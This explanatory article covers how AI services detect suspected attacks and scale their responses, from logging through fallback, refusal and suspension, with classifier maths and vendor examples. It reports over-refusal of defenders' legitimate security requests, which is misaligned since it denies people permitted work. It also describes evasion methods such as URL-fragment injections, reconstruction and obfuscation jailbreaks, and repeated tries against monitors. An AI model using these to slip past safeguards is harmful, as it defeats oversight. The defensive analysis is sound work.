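# Graduated responses to suspected attacks on AI systems

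## What a suspected attack is and who is affected by the response

Companies that offer AI models to the public use automated detectors to check requests for attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, attempts to plant instructions in a document it will read, and plain requests for help in harming someone else. Detectors make many mistakes, so services rarely treat every detection alike. They use a graduated response, a set of increasingly severe actions, each tied to a level of suspicion or possible harm. These actions range from recording the detection in a log to closing the account.

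A penetration tester is a security specialist whom an organisation pays to break into its systems so that it can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Suppose a tester finds what looks like a flaw in a client's web server and asks an AI model for exploit code (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) to check whether the flaw is real. A criminal targeting the same server could send the same request. The service can answer and keep a record, hold the answer while it checks further, pass the request to a weaker model, refuse, or start to treat the whole account as suspect. Most of these responses hinder an honest tester, but the mildest, answering and keeping a record, may give a criminal everything he asked for.

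Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists exploit generation and penetration testing in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* among the requests that may switch a conversation from Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Much less risky requests can trigger the same kind of detector. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming agent to pick out interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer works with a code repository). The service blocked the request as an apparent violation of its usage policy.

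### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. Someone might hide a forbidden question in fiction or spread it over many innocent-looking messages. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions is also attempting a jailbreak, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for its current flagship model, calls this "direct" prompt injection.

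In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Microsoft describes a hypothetical but realistic case in which a finance analyst receives a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The part of the link after the "#" contains an instruction to describe the article as highly negative. Browsers do not send that part to the website, and readers seldom look at it, but the tool copies the full address into the model's prompt, and the summary comes out slanted. If the service responded by penalising the analyst's account, it would punish the target of the attack, who did nothing unsafe.

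The penetration tester's request fits neither definition because it contains no trick. It openly asks for something that could be used to attack someone else's computers. Services also run such requests through classifiers and take the same actions in response, so in practice a "suspected attack" can be an attack on the model or one that the model might assist.

### Scores and errors

A classifier is an automated system that assesses whether a request, a document or an answer is harmful or part of an attack. Many classifiers are themselves language models, trained on both harmful and harmless examples. The output is a score, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of an attack only if the operator has calibrated the classifier, that is, checked that about nine in ten of the items scoring 0.9 really are attacks. If half of the training examples were attacks, an uncorrected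 classifier will give scores that are far too high for traffic in which one request in a thousand is an attack.

The threshold is the score, or the count of flagged events, at which the service takes a given action. With a refusal threshold of 0.8, the service answers a request that scores 0.79 and refuses one that scores 0.81. Operators can also choose a threshold by how often it would lead to a refusal, without treating it as a probability. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on defences against jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose the score at which the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

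The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example, which uses invented numbers. A service receives 100,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them are attacks. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is an attack, is 0.1%. The classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 80 are attacks.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really attacks: 80 of 1,000, or 8%.
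- A false positive is a legitimate item that the classifier flags, like the exploit request of an honest tester. There are 920 of them.

The classifier in this example errs on fewer than 1% of legitimate requests, yet more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent, because legitimate requests far outnumber attacks. Published figures do not always allow this calculation. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 2,000. At most one exchange in 2,000 was therefore a false positive, but the system's precision is unknown because the figure does not separate attacks from false positives.

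### Where the classifiers sit

A classifier can judge only the text it receives, so services place several at different points in a conversation. One that checks the user's message can stop a request before the model writes anything. But it has to judge the question alone, and the danger of many questions depends on how fully the model answers them.

Other checks cover what the model reads. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic runs its classifiers over stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected applications, as well as the typed message. Text the user never wrote can therefore set off a fallback, in which a less capable model takes over the flagged request. Any detector for indirect prompt injection also has to cover this material, because in a case like the analyst's the typed message is harmless.

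The third place a classifier can check is the answer itself. Most chat services stream an answer to the user as the model writes it, so the classifier is checking text that the user is already reading. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this check began with the Claude 4 models, and when the classifier intervenes, the stream ends with a code that marks a refusal. The user may already have part of an answer on the screen, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to treat as incomplete and discard.

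In some attacks, the question and the answer each look innocent to a classifier that reads them separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. They paid testers to attack it and compared the results with those for an older system, which used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. The testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they found so few jailbreaks of the new system. The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run.

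To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. In their first version, all traffic passed through the first classifier and about 10% went on to the second. A flag from the first classifier leads only to a closer check, so it can often flag harmless traffic without users noticing. The final version adds a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it writes instead of the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's use of similar classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an unsafe answer during generation.

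The last position is the account's history. A request for a network scan is weak evidence of an attack by itself, but stronger evidence after forty questions about one hospital's computers. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for patterns across conversations, and with the Astra model the results affect individual answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of security questions from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. An account's history can also help the user, and Anthropic is adding account trust signals to its safeguards with the aim of blocking fewer legitimate requests.

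### Who wants to know what

Every response reaches three parties, and they want different information from it.

The possible attacker wants to learn whether a detector fired, and on which words, so he can change the request and try again. A precise explanation of a refusal helps him do this. OpenAI's tests of Astra include automated attackers that work this way, probing the model, reading its replies and adjusting their strategy over several turns.

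Legitimate users want much the same facts, but for a better reason. They need to know what happened, why, and how to get their work done. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. It also estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This activity includes the work of honest testers as well as criminals, so the estimate doesn't show how many more attacks the safeguards stopped. Users who are blocked too often may leave. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, describes security researchers moving from American models to open-source ones, some of them Chinese, that they can run on their own machines. It doesn't give the number of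 researchers who have switched, but the American providers can't log the work these researchers do on their own machines.

The security team wants to know who sent the request and whether it is part of a pattern. If the attack came through a document, the team also has to find out where the document came from and what the model did after reading it. The company that runs the model and the firm whose staff use it may each have a security team. Microsoft, writing for the firm's team, points out that manipulation through ordinary language may leave no obvious trace, so an attempt to reach sensitive data can go unnoticed without logs. The firm's team needs a record even of events on which the service took no action.

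### The available actions

The table lists the actions in rough order of severity, which here means how much a wrongly flagged user stands to lose.

| Action | What the service does | What a legitimate user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Answers as usual and records the event | Some privacy |
| Further check | Holds the answer while a second check runs | Time |
| Confirmation | Asks the user to approve a step before the model takes it | Time and attention |
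| Fallback | Passes the request to a less capable model | Quality of the answer |
| Refusal | Gives no answer, or stops one partway | The answer |
| Warning | Tells the account holder that more flags will bring sanctions | Security of access |
| Restriction | Applies stricter rules or lower limits to the account | Some uses of the service |
| Suspension | Shuts the user out for a time | All access, for now |
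| Closure | Ends access for a user or a whole organisation | All access, and perhaps stored work |
| Outside report | Passes the case to the police or another body | Control over what follows |

A warning ranks above a refusal because it stays on the account and counts towards later action, even though the user may still get an answer. Any of these responses can also come with an alert, which tells the security team that a person needs to review the event. The service also has to decide whether to tell the user, since some actions, such as silent blocking, can happen without the user's knowledge.

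### Confidence and harm

A detector's confidence that a request is an attack is separate from how much harm the attack could do. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a limerick has certainly attempted a jailbreak, but this harms nobody. A question about what makes a virus spread more easily nearly always comes from a student or researcher, but in the rare case where the asker intends harm, the answer could contribute to many deaths. A service that considered only confidence would respond more severely to the limerick request than to the virus question.

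OpenAI's guide for developers bases the response on how confident the company is that a user has violated its policies. If a user is potentially violating them, the company may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier, a stable code that a developer attaches to each end user's requests. The severity of the possible harm affects which subjects can lead to such blocks, and the guide currently names risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

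Anthropic's rules for biology show how the response to the same request can change with the potential harm. A dual-use virology question (one with both peaceful and harmful applications) may cause a fallback on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers the less capable model less able to contribute to serious damage. Its billing rule depends instead on how confident it is in the detection. Anthropic charges for biology requests refused before any output but not for cybersecurity requests refused at the same point, because it measures few false positives for biology, while its cyber detector is wrong more often.

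A classifier may establish almost beyond doubt that a message asks for exploit code, but this does not show whether the sender has the owner's permission. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports on 2,390 real requests to language models from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the work of closing weak points, but none about log analysis, which involves little attack-like vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the research paper on the same data, finds that models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with equivalent meaning, even when students stated that they were defenders. The percentages describe refusals by the models themselves, so they do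 not carry over to separate classifiers. The data show how much wording can affect refusals when intent is constant, but since every request came from a defender, they cannot show how many attackers the same caution would have stopped.

The wording of a request cannot establish who is asking, so services have started to check in other ways. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a programme with a level of access for authorised exploit validation and security testing. Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation can apply for a tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development. It must document its testing team or its standing as a testing firm, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks raise confidence that the asker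 is honest but do not reduce the harm the request could cause. To limit that harm, the programme requires a deeper review for testers of power grids and interbank payment systems, which Anthropic carries out with the US government, and forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

A limit of the second kind needs its own enforcement. Anthropic's earlier rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, blocked ransomware by default, along with other uses, because they are almost always malicious. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Helton joined the verification programme in April 2026 and was approved for dual-use security work, but ransomware remained off limits. The model, Opus 4.7, then wrote ransomware on request.

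## From a score to a threshold

As the earlier example showed, one flag is weak evidence when attacks are rare. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 900 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests, so its precision is again about 8%.

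With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When the base rate b is very small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate F. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in a computer system's records. Axelsson imagined a system that produces a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the difficulty of suppressing false alarms limits such detectors more than the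 difficulty of recognising intruders does.

### Adding a second check

The operator could send all 10,890 flagged requests to a second classifier. Suppose it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's. It flags 810 of the 900 attacks and about 500 of the 9,990 legitimate requests. Precision rises to about 62%. Overall recall falls to 81%, because the first classifier missed 100 attacks and the second missed another 90.

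Odds make it easier to see what each check contributes. Before any check, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the classifier's recall to its false-positive rate. This ratio is 90 for the first classifier and 18 for the second. After both flags, the odds are about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%.

This multiplication is valid only if legitimate requests that the first classifier wrongly flags are no more likely than other legitimate requests to be flagged by the second. If both classifiers react to the word "exploit", an honest penetration tester who triggers one will probably trigger the other. If the second classifier wrongly flagged half of the legitimate requests that reach it, instead of 5%, precision would be only 14%.

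### Two-stage detection in deployed systems

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a programming model released in February, describes a system of this kind. A fast topical filter checks whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the text goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that determines which part of OpenAI's list of cyber threats it belongs to, if any. The list separates low-risk requests with both defensive and offensive uses from high-risk ones, such as large-scale scanning, and from plainly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords. The monitor is meant to identify the last two groups.

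Filtering by topic raises the base rate. If 50,000 of the million requests in the example passed the filter, including 900 of the 1,000 attacks, then attacks would make up 1.8% of what reached the monitor, eighteen times their original share. But the filter removes the easy cases, such as recipes and holiday plans. The legitimate requests that remain come from testers and system administrators and look more like attacks than ordinary traffic does, so the monitor will make more mistakes on them than on a random sample.

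OpenAI set the topical filter's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling live traffic. It tested the monitor on harder material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. The table gives the results and those that OpenAI published in July 2026 for the whole two-stage system on GPT-5.6.

| System and material | Recall | Precision |
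| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, cyber prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, cyber answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 system, cyber prompts | 74.9% | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 system, cyber answers | 79.8% | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 system, cyber overall | 80.6% | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 system, biology prompts | 87.7% | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 system, biology answers | 89.7% | Not published |
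| GPT-5.6 system, biology overall | 94.8% | Not published |

These rates come from a test, not from production. The monitor probably recognises ordinary attacks more often than the test's jailbreaks, which were chosen because they had already got past it. Its precision in production could be higher or lower than in the test. The legitimate requests in the test were unusually confusing, which lowers precision, but harmful requests were probably far more common than in live traffic, which raises it. OpenAI doesn't give the share of test examples that were harmful, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate. The figures for prompts imply a rate of about 10% if 7% of the examples were harmful, and about 57% if 30% were.

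OpenAI says it chose high recall over precision and accepts that the system will sometimes block low-risk work. It also lists the low precision as a remaining risk, because false positives create more cases to review and can delay the detection of real attackers.

The July figures can't show whether the system improved, because OpenAI used a different test set. They do offer some evidence on whether the checks on cyber prompts and cyber answers make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, and a flag from either check counted as a detection, the two together would catch about 95% of cases, but the overall figure is 80.6%. OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but on the natural reading, the two checks mostly miss the same conversations.

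OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 but did not publish accuracy figures for it. OpenAI still uses the design on GPT-6 Astra.

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage makes a rougher version of the same judgement as its second stage, rather than sorting by topic. In the early version, the first-stage model was about a third of the size of the second-stage one but used about 77% of the compute, because it ran on all the traffic and the larger model ran on only a tenth of it.

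This early version cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier before it. Much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The final version puts a linear probe in the first stage. At each token (a word or part of a word), the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model and turns it into a probability:

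p = σ(w · ψ + c)

Here ψ stands for the model's internal numbers, w for the weights learned in training and c for a constant, while σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed ψ to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the weighted sum over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word could not get a whole answer flagged. Anything the probe flags goes to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs.

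The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flags 0.05% of live traffic, while Anthropic's first system of this type had a refusal rate of 0.38%. A system can also flag less because it misses more attacks, so they had people try to break it. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. This is good evidence, but it is limited because the early cascade had passed a similar test. Expert testers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade (single methods that work on most questions in a field), though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

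Neither company's figures show how often a flag on live traffic is mistaken.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Suppose, for now, that an operator knows the probability p that a request is an attack. The operator can then assign each action two losses, one for when the request is legitimate and one for when it is an attack, and choose the action with the lowest average loss. The losses below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

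| Action | Cost if legitimate | Cost if an attack | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Second check | 1 | 20 | 1 + 19p |
| Block | 10 | 5 | 10 − 5p |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 0 | 100 − 100p |

A second check has a loss of 20 when the request is an attack because the check will miss some attacks. A block still has a loss of 5 because the attacker can try again.

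The best action changes at the probability where two actions have the same expected loss. For allowing and checking, this happens when 100p = 1 + 19p, which gives p = 1/81, or about 0.012. The threshold between checking and blocking is 0.375, and between blocking and suspending it is about 0.947. Each threshold is the extra loss the stricter action causes a legitimate user, divided by the sum of that extra loss and the loss it prevents in an attack. For the move from a check to a block, this is 9 / (9 + 15).

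In the earlier example, a request flagged once has about an 8% probability of being an attack, so under these thresholds the service should check it again. If the second classifier also flags it, the probability rises to 62% and the service should block it. If the second classifier clears it, the probability drops to about 0.9% and the service should let it through. Two flags are not enough to justify a suspension, because the operator would need further evidence about eleven times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. The account's history is the obvious place to look for it.

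Without a classifier, the 1,000 attacks would cause a total loss of 100,000 units. Blocking every request that the first classifier flags would raise the total to 114,400, because the wrongly blocked users lose more than the service gains by stopping 900 attacks. Sending the flagged requests to a second check instead would reduce it to 37,990. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would therefore do more harm than good if the operator blocked everything it flagged, but it would be very useful for choosing which requests to check again.

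This idea comes partly from the engineer C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses a machine with a "reject option", which lets it leave an unclear character to a person. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should reject any character that it has less than a 90% chance of naming correctly. A graduated response replaces the single reject option with several intermediate actions.

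### Scores that are not probabilities

The derivation requires a probability, but most classifiers produce an uncalibrated score. If half of a classifier's training examples were attacks, but only one request in 1,000 is an attack in real traffic, a score of 0.9 means the odds of an attack are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Under the costs above, the service should answer that request. Blocking would be justified only if the score were above 0.998.

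Correcting for the base rate works only if the attacks and legitimate requests in live traffic otherwise resemble those in the training data. To check this, the operator has to sample real requests, have people label them, and compare the share of attacks at each score with the score. This is slow at the low end, because reviewers would have to read about 10,000 of the requests that the classifier in the example leaves unflagged to find one attack, on average. At the high end, the labels are uncertain. OpenAI notes that even experts with a shared set of definitions may disagree about borderline cases.

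A score that is calibrated on average can also be wrong for a particular group. If one request in 20 from some set of accounts is an attack, a single flag from the same classifier means an 83% probability of an attack, which is high enough for a block. For a group with fewer attacks than average, the same flag means a probability of less than 8%. This difference gives OpenAI a reason to make Astra stricter with accounts that it considers higher risk.

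Operators can avoid calibration by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. OpenAI did this when it required its topical filter to catch 90% of cybersecurity content, and Cunningham and colleagues did it with their 0.1% refusal rate. Such a threshold still implies a view about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody has written it down.

When a tester measures both kinds of error, we can estimate that view. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on two of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the harmless ones, while Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. If live traffic behaved like the test and contained one harmful request in 1,000, switching from Sol's safeguards to Astra's would stop 167 more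 harmful requests in every million and refuse about 37,000 more legitimate ones. The switch would be worth making only if a missed harmful request did more than 220 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. The real number of extra refusals is probably far smaller, because most traffic has nothing to do with biology. And when the danger is a biological weapon, many people would accept far more than 220 mistaken refusals to stop one harmful request.

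### Attackers who change their requests

Scores are calibrated on past traffic, and attackers have a reason to make future traffic different. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers with two kinds of attack, both of which lower the score without making the request any less dangerous. In a reconstruction attack, the testers scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking text, for example as fragments returned by different functions in a computer program, and told the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, they had the model disguise its answer, perhaps by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

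Disguising an attack can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. But an attack can also leave performance almost unchanged. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of security tasks under a jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search, and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

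Attackers can also try again. If a classifier has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with its monitor switched on. In about ten hours of manual work, its testers developed a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. Testers working for OpenAI spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful text that the monitor would let through. They submitted 279 examples, and experts confirmed 132 of them.

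Skilled attackers learn to keep their scores down, so the highest-scoring requests may come increasingly from clumsy attackers and from honest professional testers, who have no reason to disguise what they are doing. Even if a threshold was right when the operator set it, it can end up penalising people for being open about what they want, unless the operator keeps measuring precision and retrains the classifier on new attacks.

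### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The table assigned a loss of 100 to a successful attack. An operator might estimate the loss from password theft using past fraud losses, but there is no such record for help with a biological weapon. If that loss were ten million units, blocking would have a lower expected loss than allowing once the probability of an attack passed one in a million. No classifier can reliably distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million, so the threshold would have no practical meaning.

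Some people conclude that severity should override confidence, and that a service should block every request on the most dangerous subjects, whatever the score. This is a reasonable response to a harm that nobody can measure or undo. In one sense, it also follows from the calculation, since a great enough harm lowers the threshold until nearly every request on the subject exceeds it.

The rule still requires a judgment of confidence, because a classifier has to use a score and a threshold to decide whether a question about interpreting a blood test belongs to the forbidden subject. Whether severity justifies acting on weak evidence also depends on the action. Blocking prevents the harm and places a modest burden on an innocent user. Suspension places ten times that burden on the user in the table and is worth it only if blocked attackers often succeed later. If the harm remaining after a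 block were 1,000 units instead of 5, suspension would have a lower expected harm than blocking at probabilities above about 8%, instead of 95%. An operator that wants to suspend people on weak evidence because the subject is dangerous should therefore be able to show that attackers often succeed despite its blocks.

Better estimates of severity would help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each newly discovered jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rank jailbreaks by urgency, which is easier than estimating the harm from a single request.

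### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example of setting thresholds with severe harm in mind. Anthropic deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were likely to be benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

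When the threshold is set by weighing the harm of each kind of error, the margin is just a low threshold, justified by the serious harm of missed attacks. It also gives some protection against disguise. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and a trick lowers its score to 0.6. The request would get past a threshold of 0.8, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.4 would still block it. Anthropic similarly says that many jailbreaks reach only into the margin, where the requests they unblock are very unlikely to be harmful.

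A dispute in June tested this argument. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for almost three weeks. Anthropic maintained that the technique had elicited only routine defensive work. Every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

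The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, argues that the only real fix for such a jailbreak is a classifier accurate enough to allow the defensive request, because then there is nothing to trick the model into doing. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, this is a strong objection to the new classifier, because users lost some harmless help while attackers lost nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model. The objection is less persuasive against the margin as a whole. A classifier that could always tell defensive work from an attack wouldn't need a margin, but nobody has built one, and the wording of a request often doesn't show which it is.

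In biology, Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the company's tests suggested the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic also says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. It therefore weighed the harm of mistaken blocks against the harm of having no Fable 5 at all, and accepted mistaken blocks for biologists so that programmers and others could have the model sooner.

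The August update reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users should now have far fewer problems with questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

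An operator can always cut false positives by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. Retraining can avoid that loss, because a better classifier gives harmless requests lower scores without lowering the scores of dangerous ones. Anthropic attributes the 85% improvement to retraining and says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. It gives no recall figure for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more missed attacks.

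## Responses to a single request

When a request crosses a threshold, the service can choose among the responses below, which affect only that request. They differ in how much of the answer the user receives and when.

| Response | What reaches the user |
| --- | --- |
| Log only | The normal answer |
| Annotate | The normal answer, with a label for the developer's software |
| Delay for a further check | The normal answer after a wait, or nothing |
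| Hold for approval | Nothing until a person agrees |
| Answer in part | The answer without the harmful or sensitive portion |
| Fallback | A weaker model's answer |
| Block before output | A refusal or an error |
| Stop mid-answer | The beginning of an answer, then a refusal |

### Logging and annotating

A log entry goes into the operator's records for someone to read later. An annotation goes to the developer's software with the answer, and the software can act on it immediately, for example by cancelling a payment the model was about to make.

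Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* gives the annotation format used on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The annotation for a suspected jailbreak has two fields, which record whether the classifier detected an attack and whether the service filtered the prompt. If the first is true and the second is false, the model answered a request that the classifier had flagged. According to *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI* (singhabhi, 2025), Microsoft's security product Defender for Cloud also passes the detection to the customer's security team.

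Neither response stops an attack. Developers mainly use them to learn what a filter would block before they turn on blocking. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this detect mode. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer sets a violence filter to its strictest level but configures it to take no action. The developer can see from the record that the filter detected violence with low confidence and did nothing, and that the same setting would have blocked the text in live use.

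Suppose a developer runs a filter in this mode on 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks, and has people label every request the filter flags. These numbers are invented.

| Classifier's confidence | Requests flagged | Real attacks | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Medium | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| Low | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |

Blocking the high and medium groups would stop 70 attacks and 130 legitimate requests. Blocking the low group as well would stop ten more attacks and 790 more legitimate requests. Based on the losses used earlier to choose between actions, the service should block the high group and run a second check on the medium group, while a second check on the low group is only just justified.

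A Bedrock filter takes the same action on every prompt it detects, so it can't vary the action by confidence on its own. A developer could leave the filter in detect mode and write software that chooses an action based on the filter's confidence, but then a bug in that software would leave the service unprotected.

### Delaying the answer

OpenAI describes delayed streaming as an initial, lower-consequence step for a user who may be violating its policies. Instead of sending the answer as the model writes it, the service does the following:

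1. It accepts the request but sends none of the answer.
2. It runs additional checks while the user waits.
3. If the checks pass, the answer begins to stream.
4. If the checks fail, the request stops and the user never receives a word of the answer.

OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar check in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. The user doesn't have to do anything while the check runs, and a notice about it doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation.

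Delaying flagged requests for a second check spares most wrongly flagged users from a refusal. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the first one wrongly flagged 9,990 of a million requests. A service that blocked on that flag would refuse all of them. If it delayed them for the second check, all 9,990 would wait, but only about 500 would be refused.

How long users wait depends on what the second check reads. Suppose the model takes 20 seconds to write an answer and the check takes one second. If the check reads only the question, the first words appear about a second late. If it reads the complete answer, the user sees nothing for 21 seconds. A programming agent that can't use an answer until it is complete is delayed by only one second either way. OpenAI doesn't publish how long its checks take.

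AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for scanning an answer in chunks. In the default synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so the user may read harmful text before the guardrail blocks the rest. Synchronous mode prevents this, but it may still release the start of an answer that is harmful only as a whole. For example, a list of ingredients in the first chunk may look harmless until the instructions arrive in the tenth.

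### Holding a step for approval

A hold for approval works like a delay, except that it ends when a person reaches a verdict rather than an automated check. A hold is most useful when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as sending emails or running programs. Suppose an agent reads an email in which an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. If the service pauses before the agent sends anything and shows the user the proposed message, the user will probably notice that they never asked for it.

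Asking the user for approval is useless if the user is the suspected attacker, because an attacker will give it. The approval then has to come from someone else, such as the customer's administrator.

Microsoft lets developers check an agent's proposed action before it reaches a tool, and check what the tool returns. For agents, however, the only available response is to annotate and block. A developer who wants a person to decide has to build that step separately. Developers also can't run these checks on an agent in annotate-only mode to count false positives before turning on blocking.

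### Withholding part or all of an answer

A service can remove the part of an answer that caused the flag. AWS, for example, can replace an email address with a tag and leave the surrounding text intact. It offers this masking only for sensitive information, where the words to remove are easy to identify. Exploit code is harder to mask because the danger doesn't come from any single word.

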